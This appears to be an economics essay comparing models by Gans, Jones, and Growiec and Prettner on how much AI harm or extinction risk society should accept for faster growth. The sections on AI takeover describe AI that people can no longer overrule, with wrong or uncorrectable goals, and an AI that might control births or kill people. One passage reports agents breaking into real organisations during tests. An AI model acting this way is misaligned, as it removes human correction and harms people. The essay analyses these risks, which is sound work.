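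An experiment also has to produce knowledge that remains useful. Tewari argues that a firm may learn a lot from running AI in production but be unable to use any of that knowledge once it replaces a badly designed system. A society faces the same problem with each new generation of AI.

Governments have some experience of supervised trials through regulatory sandboxes. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development considers sandboxes most useful when regulation is uncertain and the potential for innovation is high, because live testing can provide insights that consultations and pilot projects cannot easily match. Those insights come from involving real customers, whom the tests can harm.

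Even a test meant to involve no outsiders may affect them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a separate market for AI agents to trade in would have no value if it were completely sealed off from the human economy. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during another evaluation. Learning about harms in the lab can therefore carry some of the danger that Gans's model attributes only to use.

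### Letting someone else go first

In Gans's model, one planner bears the risk of the experiment and benefits from the result, but he points out that real policymakers are national and can learn from what happens abroad. This gives each country a reason to wait for the others. With a belief of 40 per cent and free stopping, a country that uses AI everywhere expects to gain 0.34. If its neighbour uses AI everywhere instead, and the harm would be the same in both places, the first country learns just as much without risking the damage and expects to gain 0.54. If both wait, neither learns anything and each gains 0.

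This is the reverse of the rivalry between firms, which pushes each to adopt AI before the others. Which pressure is stronger depends on how much a country gains by adopting early and whether the harm would stay in the country that ran the experiment.

### Reducing the harm instead of looking for it

A society can also prepare for AI's harms before it knows whether they will occur. Gans calls this mitigation, by which he means reducing the damage d, though elsewhere in this literature the word usually means lowering the probability of catastrophe. His examples include spending on social security, cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. He also suggests a digital library of historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter. People could use it to recognise AI-made forgeries of the past, but it would have to be built before those forgeries appeared.

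Mitigation makes learning less valuable. For a planner who can stop and who believes there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is harmful, knowing the truth before the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × (3 − 1), or 0.54. Reducing d from 3 to 2 halves this to 0.27. If d fell to 1, the knowledge would be worth nothing, because even a harmful AI would do no more damage than good. A society that has prepared well therefore has less need to learn about harms by using AI.

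Gans's model does not support his further conclusion that mitigation would reduce adoption when people learn by use and can stop. Lower damage makes learning less valuable, but it also reduces the expected harm from first-period use, and the second effect is larger. When d falls from 3 to 2, a planner with a belief of 30 per cent gains 0.67 instead of 0.64 from using AI at once rather than only in the second period. The highest belief at which full use is worthwhile also rises, from 49 to 66 per cent.

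With lab learning and irreversible adoption, mitigation also leads to earlier adoption, because being stuck with a harmful AI does less damage. If q is one half, the planner adopts at once when its belief that the AI is harmful is at most 41 per cent, up from 26 per cent without mitigation.

It is also easier to stop using a harmful technology if there is an alternative. Gans points to nuclear power, where choices based on military needs helped lock the industry into its early designs, even though other designs might have been safer or more efficient. He suggests public funding for kinds of AI that the market neglects, so that a regulator who discovers harm in the dominant kind has an alternative to promote.

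### Harm that continues after the experiment

In the reversible version of Gans's model, all damage ends when people stop using AI. For a planner who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is harmful, full use is worth 0.34. That gain would disappear if using a harmful AI also did permanent damage worth 0.85 today, because the expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.34. Damage of 0.85 is less than AI's benefit in a single period. Stolen data or lost public trust could easily do more damage than that, which would make the experiment a mistake.

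In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance their AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely the further that firm gets ahead of the threshold. Moving faster can therefore create the danger as well as reveal it. Waiting has value even if nobody learns from it whether AI is harmful, because the same capability becomes safer as the threshold rises.

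Waiting can also be dangerous if people keep using the AI they already have, since in Gan's model a pause removes only the danger of moving to a stronger system. If today's models had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance of a catastrophe during a year's pause would be 11 per cent. By contrast, Gans's planner risks no damage in a period without AI, so his model understates the risk of a pause that leaves existing systems running.

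The value of a pause also depends on what people do during it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that safety research continues while capabilities stand still, and that half of its normal progress needs no dedicated computing power. The hazard from existing models therefore falls as the pause goes on. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model combines such progress with learning whether AI is harmful. It assumes that a harmful technology can become safe over time, but that this happens more slowly the more widely people use it. None of these papers measures how quickly safety work reduces the danger, and Gan says that nobody has.

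### Harm that appears too late

Gans cites leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as reasons to take unforeseen harms seriously. But these examples also count against learning by use. People used both products on an enormous scale before governments banned them, and that use alone did not reveal the harm in time.

In his model, experimenting is much less worthwhile if some harms appear late. Suppose that even full use reveals a real danger before the second period only half the time. The planner who initially puts the probability of danger at 40 per cent would still continue after a first period with no visible harm, because that probability would have fallen to 25 per cent. But if the harm was slow to appear, the damage would continue through the second period. This lowers the value of full use from 0.34 to −0.02, so the planner should not start.

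Early evidence can also mislead people about how large the harm is. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the short-run effect of an AI product equals its long-run effect plus a random error, so a trial may make a product look better or worse than it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that later information may change what earlier results mean. A side effect might become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a quick, large release nor a long, small trial would reveal it.

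Koh and Sanguanmoo see some support for learning by use in recent history. In June 2026, they judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. But three years is a short time to judge slow harms such as lost skills or weaker schooling.

### When nobody is left to learn

Gans mainly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he cites Jones for existential risks. The distinction matters because his argument for experimenting depends on being able to stop after bad news, and extinction would leave no one to stop or to learn from the result.

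Experiments could still reduce the risk of extinction if a dangerous AI usually caused smaller accidents first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is capable of causing extinction, and four out of five such AIs would give a clear warning in time for people to stop. Even if everyone heeded the warning, a 2 per cent chance of extinction would remain. Watching the experiment more closely would not lower it, because the fifth AI would show no signs of danger beforehand. The planner can only decide whether the benefits of AI are worth that risk.

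## How much extinction risk extra consumption is worth

Jones's simple model gives a rule for when a risk of this kind is worth taking. In each year that the world uses AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a chance h that everyone dies. The world decides once how many years to use AI. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately. If people survive, they consume the same amount every year from then on.

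One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by the proportion g. If g is 10 per cent, each later year gains a tenth of a year's consumption. The extra year of AI also brings a chance h of losing all the later years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. The world should therefore keep using AI as long as h × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g/h

According to the summary of Jones's 2023 talk on the model at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, neither population size nor the discount rate affects this rule. Both multiply the gain and the loss equally.

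For the average American today, v is about 6. If AI brings growth g of 10 per cent and a yearly risk h of 1 per cent, g/h is 10, so the world should use AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/h is 5, which v already exceeds, so the world should never use AI. At that growth rate, the highest yearly risk at which the world should start using AI is 10/6, or 1.67 per cent. This limit is the same for every level of risk aversion γ, because Jones sets v at 6 today in all his calculations.

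### How quickly a year of life gains value

As people get richer, they would give up more consumption to stay alive, and γ sets how fast v rises. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, Jones's utility function with γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c. A 1 per cent rise in consumption adds 0.01/c to utility, so v is utility divided by 1/c, or 7c − 1. Doubling consumption from today's average raises v from 6 to 13. With γ = 1, utility is 6 + ln c and a 1 per cent rise in consumption always adds 0.01, so v is also 6 + ln c, and the same doubling raises it only to 6.7.

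The next table shows when the world should stop using AI if g is 10 per cent and h is 1 per cent.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility (γ = 1), the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. By comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the planner stops once consumption has risen 57 per cent. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would produce the same rise in about 23 years.

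Faster growth widens this difference. If AI brought growth of 30 per cent a year at the same yearly risk, the planner with log utility would use it for 80 years and accept a total risk of 55 per cent. The planner with γ = 2 would use it for 5 years and accept 5 per cent, hardly more than before, because v rises so quickly with consumption.

### Growth that would happen anyway

Jones's simple model overstates the benefit of using AI because it assumes that consumption stops growing when AI use ends. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* modifies his model by adding growth of 2 per cent a year whenever AI is not in use and by spreading the growth and the risk over time. With γ just above 1, the planner then uses AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total risk falls from 31 to 14 per cent.

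With γ = 2, the planner no longer uses AI. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a future with ordinary growth is worth 7/0.04 − 1/0.06, or about 158 years of today's consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing that future is an expected loss of 1.58 years. In return, a year of AI adds 8 percentage points of growth, which leaves consumption permanently 8 per cent higher. That is worth only 0.08/0.06, or 1.33 years, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. The simple model therefore seemed to justify a 4 per cent risk for growth that people could mostly have had safely by waiting.

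### A single gamble, and the ceiling on utility

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent from the start. The world either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time extinction risk p. Jones discounts future well-being at an effective rate of 2 per cent a year, half of which reflects people's ordinary chance of dying.

With γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10 per cent growth it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 341.7. The planner should therefore adopt AI if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, so the risk cutoff p* is 4.9 per cent. Jones also calculates the cutoff for a *singularity*, which he defines as AI making consumption infinite. In this case, that happens as soon as the world adopts AI.

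| γ | p* with 10% growth | p* with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These cutoffs assume that AI has no effect on death rates. They would be much higher if it also let people live longer.

Infinite consumption adds so little when γ is 2 because utility can never exceed 7, and the average American already has 6. If everyone had a utility of 7 for ever, the future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth already provides 325 of that. A singularity can therefore add at most 25, or 7.1 per cent of the total, so accepting a higher extinction risk than 7.1 per cent to get one would lower expected welfare. Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10 per cent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true when γ is 2 or 3, but not when it is close to 1.

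At γ = 1.01, utility still has a ceiling, at 106, nearly 18 times today's level, but people would have to consume about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much as Americans do now to get halfway there. The 93 per cent cutoff assumes such amounts are possible. When γ is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

### After an AI takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also ask how much risk a planner should accept, but they focus on extinction through an AI takeover. They imagine AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In a takeover, this AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer overrule it. They argue that growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year would require a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They also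 expect competition to push firms towards a takeover, because a firm that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not.

The takeover goes well if the AI pursues human welfare and can correct its idea of what that means as it learns more. This outcome is called *cornucopia*. The takeover goes badly if the AI starts with the wrong goals, or if its goals are right at first but it cannot correct them later. For example, the AI might disregard people, or it might promote growth without noticing that the resulting pollution was slowly becoming lethal. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on factories that only it could run. People would then have to rebuild an economy with their own labour and whatever technology they could recover, and the reversion cost might be more than humanity could survive.

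The probability of doom depends on four others: that such AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong, and that its goals, if they began well, cannot be corrected. If each is 50 per cent, the chance of doom is about 19 per cent, with 12.5 per cent from wrong goals and 6.25 per cent from uncorrectable ones. The chance of cornucopia is 6 per cent. If instead AI is certain to arrive, the chances of takeover and of wrong goals are 30 per cent each, and the chance of uncorrectable goals is still 50 per cent, the chance of doom is almost the same, at 19.5 per cent, but the chance of cornucopia rises to 10.5 per cent. Two people who agree about the chance of doom can therefore disagree about whether the gamble is worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner made up these numbers to illustrate the range of expert opinion.

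They then compare a takeover that brings growth of 30 per cent a year with a future of 1.75 per cent growth and no takeover, using a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

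They consider γ = 1.5 realistic, so their main result is that the planner should accept at most a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction. (One passage gives 0.0028 per cent, but their table and discussion both give 0.28.) The 196 years come from the same calculation. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after year 196 carries 0.28 per cent of the total weight, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of losing everything now.

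If extinction would come 50 years after the takeover because the AI could not correct its goals, the planner accepts a 1.2 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner accepts a takeover only when the risk barely rises with consumption.

### What the planner would pay to avoid doom

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that nobody can stop the takeover, and ask what share of consumption people should give up every year, forever, to make it safe. They calculate this share using log utility, which they consider cautious because a higher γ would make the share even larger.

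| Danger that the payment removes | Share of consumption given up |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years if people survive | 94% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus 1% after 50 years | 25% |

In the example, a safe future has an average utility of about 20.8 a year, with later years discounted, so a 10 per cent chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 2.08 a year. With log utility, giving up a share s of consumption lowers utility by −ln(1 − s) in every year. The two losses are equal when s is 0.875, which gives the 87.5 per cent figure.

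These shares are less drastic than they sound, because the economy would be growing at 30 per cent a year. Someone who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be back at today's living standard in about seven years, and would be far richer after that. We can infer little from this result about what people would sacrifice now, before the growth has happened.

### Why their planner is so much more cautious

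With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction for growth of 10 per cent, while Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 0.001 per cent risk for growth of 30 per cent. Nearly all of this difference comes from the value assigned to being alive in each model.

Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to the utility of living at subsistence. They do not choose the subsistence level to match what people pay to avoid risks. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so if people consume $40,000 a year, subsistence is less than a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

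The next table shows how the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction changes when v is 6, as in Jones's calibration, and everything else stays the same as in Growiec and Prettner.

| γ | Value of a year of life in their model | Cutoff in their model | Cutoff if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The subsistence level matters little with log utility, but with γ = 1.5 it reduces the cutoff from 16 per cent to 0.28 per cent. Without it, the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept certain extinction after 63 years instead of 196, and the limit on a lasting yearly risk would rise from about 0.009 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. With a more plausible subsistence level of a fiftieth of today's consumption, or $800 a year, the same planner would accept a risk of about 9 per cent.

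Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on a value of life dozens of times higher than people's choices suggest. Their results on willingness to pay are less sensitive to this value. With log utility and v = 6, people should still give up 80 per cent of their consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

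### The evidence on risk aversion

Macroeconomists usually set γ at 1 or higher. Growiec and Prettner support their value of 1.5 by citing research by Robert Hall, Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen, which draws on people's ordinary decisions, such as how much to save and work. These decisions involve changes in income that people might experience, not a 55-fold rise.

It is also unclear whether this kind of evidence measures the right thing. In the utility function that both papers use, γ determines both how much people dislike gambles and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model cannot separate the two. In Jones's rule, γ also determines how fast the value of life rises with income. People could strongly dislike financial gambles without their value of life rising as quickly as γ = 2 implies.

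This last role can be tested more directly. If consumption doubled, the dollar value of a year of life would rise 2.2-fold with γ = 1, 4.3-fold with γ = 2 and 8.5-fold with γ = 3. The US Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life in proportion to real income, so it would roughly double that value. This is closest to the result for γ = 1, at which Jones's planner takes enormous risks. The department's rule is only an administrative convention for modest changes in income, but it suggests that γ = 2 may make the planner too cautious.

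Jones has a different argument for γ above 1. With γ at or below 1, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and he finds this unappealing. Many people would agree, but he is choosing a utility function because of the answer it gives. Someone who objects to the planner's choice could instead reject the premise of infinite consumption, which Growiec and Prettner consider physically impossible, and keep log utility for ordinary incomes.

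### Richer than anyone has ever been

Even good evidence on γ at today's incomes would not establish its value at much higher incomes. Suppose γ is 2 until people are ten times as rich as the average American, and utility is logarithmic after that, so each further doubling of consumption adds the same small amount. No survey of ordinary households could distinguish this function from Jones's. With 10 per cent growth, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 8.3 per cent. With infinite consumption, it would jump from 7.1 to 100 per cent, because utility would no longer have a ceiling. Jones's results for fast growth are therefore fairly robust to this change, but his results for a singularity depend entirely on how utility behaves at very high incomes, which nobody can check.

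One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects to making this extrapolation at all. After a singularity there might be digital people who could alter and copy themselves, and extra wealth might not lose its value for them as it does for humans. Their existence would also change how many lives were at stake. This objection could support taking either more risk or less. If such people could make good use of unlimited wealth, reaching that future would be worth more, but extinction would also destroy more if humanity could reach the same future safely later.

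With γ = 2, people already have six-sevenths of the highest possible utility. They refuse the gamble on AI because it could add at most the remaining seventh, while extinction would take away everything they have. Another participant sums up the paper by saying that people who don't care much about wonderful or terrible futures won't sacrifice much to achieve or avoid them. This is right about wonderful futures but wrong about extinction.

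### Where to put the zero for death

Jones sets the utility of death at zero. Any other number would do, because the cutoff depends on the gap between the utility of life and that of death. He chooses this gap so that v is 6 for the average American. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, doubling v to 12 would lower the cutoff from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent, while halving it to 3 would raise the cutoff to 8.7 per cent. The estimate of v therefore deserves about as much attention as the growth rate.

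A utility function that fits the average American can give absurd results for poorer people. With γ = 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Jones notes that Americans have around 50 times the living standard of people in the least developed countries. His function with γ = 2 gives those people a utility of 7 − 50, or −43, which would mean they were better off dead. A planner who used it for the whole world would count their extinction as a benefit. Log utility gives them a positive value, 2.1.

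If the planner considered extinction twice as bad as the lost well-being alone, each of the one-off cutoffs would halve. One reason to treat extinction differently from individual deaths is that children usually outlive their parents. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that having children can wholly or partly offset the risk of one's own death, but not the risk of human extinction. Wages for riskier jobs would not reflect this difference, since most workers expect their families to survive them.

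### Rich people, poor people and entrepreneurs

The planner in these models chooses for everyone, but people at different incomes would choose differently. The next table applies Jones's rule to individuals. It gives the highest yearly extinction risk at which each person would want the world to start using AI, if it raised their own consumption by 10 per cent a year.

| Person's consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
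|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| US average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Twice the average | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ten times the average | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.02% |

If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, people would want AI to run until their own consumption reached about $63,000, the level at which v is 10. Someone who consumes $20,000 would want it to run for more than 11 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent. The average American would want to stop after 4.5 years, and anyone already above $63,000 would not want to start. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the average American would not want to start either, but someone who consumes $20,000 would still want about five years of AI.

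Poorer countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to take risks with AI, as Jones told SIEPR. This holds only if the growth reaches them. Jones assumes the same rise in consumption for everyone, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion calls it naive to expect AI to benefit people so evenly. If AI raised a poor person's consumption by 2 per cent a year instead of 10, the highest risk they would accept would also fall to a fifth, from 4 to 0.8 per cent when γ is 2.

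People with the same income also differ in their tolerance for risk. Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner say the same of the heads of leading AI companies, who probably succeeded in part because they were willing to gamble. They add that competition may push these people to take risks they would prefer to avoid. But they also cite an evolutionary argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. If so, humanity's tolerance for extinction risk could be lower than its everyday choices suggest, even while a few people with an unusually high tolerance for risk make the decisions.

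Wealth should make an entrepreneur more cautious, but a large share of the profits from AI could outweigh that effect. Suppose an entrepreneur with log utility consumes ten times the US average and expects AI to raise that consumption by 30 per cent a year. If the yearly extinction risk is 2 per cent, the entrepreneur would want to run AI for 22 years, exposing everyone to a total risk of 36 per cent. At the same yearly risk, the average American, whose consumption would grow by 10 per cent a year, would not want to run it at all.

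## Longer lives, future generations and the discount rate

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent a year would probably also cure diseases, so in his second model Jones assumes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Life expectancy then rises from 100 to 200 years, and the risk cutoff p* rises sharply.

| γ | p* with 10% growth, death rate unchanged | p* with 10% growth, death rate halved |
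|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, the future without AI is still worth 325. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy later years. The future with AI is therefore worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent.

Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff would still be 26 per cent, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 30 per cent. Extra consumption soon adds little because utility has an upper bound, whereas a second century of life is worth as much as the first if the planner does not discount it. With γ = 2, raising life expectancy from 100 to 110 years would justify as much extinction risk as raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent.

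Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive. Suppose AI brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 per cent but cuts the yearly risk of dying from other causes from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Each person's total risk of death is still 1 per cent a year, so a selfish person would accept AI for even a tiny gain in consumption.

The model exaggerates what halving the death rate would achieve. It assumes people have the same chance of dying at every age, so halving that chance doubles life expectancy. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age. Halving them would give a 70-year-old the risk of a 62-year-old, which would add about eight years to life, not a hundred. To double lifespans, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing.

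### A more patient planner

Jones specifies only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. If the birth rate is 1 per cent, which keeps the population level without AI, the discount rate ρ in his main results is 2 per cent. He then lowers it by 1.45 percentage points, to 0.55 per cent. The table gives the cutoffs for these two discount rates and some others, when γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite.

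| Discount rate ρ | p*, death rate unchanged | p*, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 0.51% | 2.9% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | any risk below 100% |

If AI does not lengthen lives, a more patient planner accepts less risk, and the cutoff falls towards zero. Ordinary growth would make people more than seven times as rich within a century, bringing utility to 6.86 out of a maximum of 7. AI would only bring these gains forward, while extinction would eliminate the utility of every later century.

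In Jones's simple model, the discount rate has a similar effect if the economy still grows at 2 per cent whenever AI is off. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth from AI, the highest yearly risk at which the world should start using AI is 0.84 per cent at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and 0.4 per cent at 1 per cent. Without growth when AI is off, the limit is 1.67 per cent at any discount rate.

Patience has the opposite effect under log utility, because faster growth then keeps adding to well-being for ever. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with log utility accepts a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction in exchange for 30 per cent growth when the discount rate is 3 per cent, and an 88 per cent risk when it is 0.2 per cent. With γ = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer, the accepted risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent over the same range, although they conclude that more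 patient people would accept more risk.

If AI lengthens lives, Jones's patient planner, with a discount rate of 0.55 per cent, accepts an existential risk of up to 91 per cent even when γ is 2 or 3.

### Where the extra welfare comes from

The 91 per cent depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate at a fixed share of the population, so when the death rate falls by half a percentage point, the population grows half a point faster for ever. After 100 years it is 65 per cent larger than it would have been, and after 1,000 years about 150 times as large. If the planner discounts the future at 0.55 per cent a year, the number of people grows almost as fast as the weight on each person shrinks, so the total weight on future people becomes very large. At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, it would be infinite.

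Jones recognises this concern and gives another example to show that his conclusion does not depend on permanent population growth. Suppose 100 million people are born every year and each lives for exactly 100 years. The world then has 10 billion people. If AI doubles lifespans, it will have 20 billion, all with the same well-being per year as before. A planner who adds up well-being without discounting values the second world twice as highly, and so accepts up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to reach it:

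(1 − p) × 20 billion = 10 billion, so p = 50%

This example removes the permanent growth but still has a larger population. If people who lived twice as long had half as many children, 50 million would be born each year and the population would stay at 10 billion. Total well-being would be the same as before, and the planner would accept no risk to get the longer lives. The 50 per cent cutoff also assumes that lifespans double. If lives lengthened only from 80 to 88 years, with births unchanged, the cutoff would be 9 per cent.

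People's impatience about their own lives also lowers the cutoff. A planner might give all generations equal weight but accept that people discount their own later years at 1 per cent a year. With a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, a lifetime is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, years of well-being at birth. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. If the number of births stays the same, the cutoff is 25 per cent, half the earlier figure. Jones's 91 per cent comes from applying one low discount rate to both a person's later years and later generations.

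AI could also affect births. If the population grew at a yearly rate n while the world used AI, Jones's rule for stopping would change from v = g/h to v = g/(h − n), because new people offset expected deaths. With 10 per cent growth, a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years if the population is constant. If AI increases the population by 0.5 per cent a year, the planner continues for 11 years and accepts a total risk of 10 per cent instead of 4 per cent. If AI increases it by 1 per cent a year, the planner never stops.

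The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that such a planner would ruin humanity by taking gambles like this repeatedly. In the steady-state example, suppose the planner accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction for each doubling of lifespans. After five doublings, there would be a 3 per cent chance that people live for 3,200 years and a 97 per cent chance that humanity is extinct, yet expected well-being would be no lower than at the start.

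### Whose well-being counts

The planner in these examples is a *total utilitarian*, who adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. An *average utilitarian* considers the average well-being of the people alive at each date. A third kind of planner might count only people who are alive today. The next table gives the cutoff for each planner when AI halves the death rate and raises growth to 10 per cent. It uses γ = 2 and a birth rate of 1 per cent unless stated otherwise.

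| Planner | p*, ρ = 2% | p*, ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Total, birth rate unchanged | 29% | 91% |
| Total, births fall to keep the population level | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Average | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Halfway between total and average, birth rate unchanged | 17% | 47% |
| Counts only people alive today | 22% | 36% |

For the average utilitarian, who averages welfare over the people alive at each date, longer lives add nothing, so the cutoff is the same as if AI affected only consumption. If one person lives for 200 years instead of two people living for 100 years each, the average at each date is unchanged, but an average over whole lives would double. Averaging over whole lives seems closer to what people want from medicine, but it gives extinction little weight, because the deaths of everyone alive would barely lower the average over all the lives ever lived. Averaging at each date requires an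 assumption about extinction, since there is no average once nobody exists. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets the value after extinction at zero.

Both views have well-known problems. Under the total view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happier one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI pursuing average welfare might keep the human population small by controlling births or even killing people. They also describe a Rawlsian planner, who cares only about the worst-off person and so sees no benefit in AI unless it helps that person.

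If we count only people alive today, their longer lives matter even without population growth. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. The table shows the same if births fall to keep the population level, but not if the birth rate is unchanged. The highest acceptable risk depends mainly on how much longer people would live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 97 per cent if AI would extend people's remaining lives from 40 to 1,400 years. Counting only people alive today treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of all of them, and their unborn grandchildren count only insofar as people alive today care about them.

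harsimony tries to find a middle way by giving each extra person less weight as the population grows. If AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the total view would accept a 52 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent in Jones's version. Valuing the logarithm of population lowers this to 36 per cent, and a more strongly curved function lowers it to 8 per cent.

The logarithmic version is flawed because its cutoff depends on the units used for population. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, on the grounds that the units make no difference. But the model gives extinction a value of zero, and the logarithm of 1 is also zero, so today's population adds no value. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff is 53 per cent if the starting population is 1, 19 per cent if it is 8 (in billions) and 10 per cent if it is 8,000,000,000. The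 8 per cent figure is more robust. It hardly changes with population growth, because a few more people add almost nothing when there are already billions, and it is close to the 7.1 per cent that Jones finds for infinite consumption alone.

Neither economics nor philosophy has settled which of these views is right, and a government would need one that its citizens could accept. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on a prominent argument for *longtermism*, which gives great weight to future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Jones's patient planner would instead expose everyone alive now to a 90 per cent risk of death out of concern for future generations.

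### Fewer dangers from other causes

A well-behaved AI might lower the risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or pandemics, which would raise the cutoff under every view in the table, including the average one. Unlike deaths from old age, deaths from extinction cannot be offset by later births. If those dangers add up to 0.1 per cent a year and AI would remove them, the cutoff for a planner who expects the population to stay level would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent at a discount rate of 2 per cent, and from 2.4 to 18 per cent at a rate of 0.55 per cent.

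Growiec and Prettner build a model of discounting on this difference. Suppose that each year a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. A selfish person with no other reason for impatience discounts next year by about 1.1 per cent, and does not care which of the two risks would kill them. Someone who values their descendants' well-being as much as their own, in a family of constant size, discounts next year by only 0.1 per cent. In a third case, the discount rate is based on the interests of a person's genes. A child carries about half of those genes, so births only partly make up for deaths, and the rate lies between the other two.

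Extinction risk is part of the discount rate in every case. Growiec and Prettner therefore argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people expect to work, because a successful measure would also lower the discount rate.

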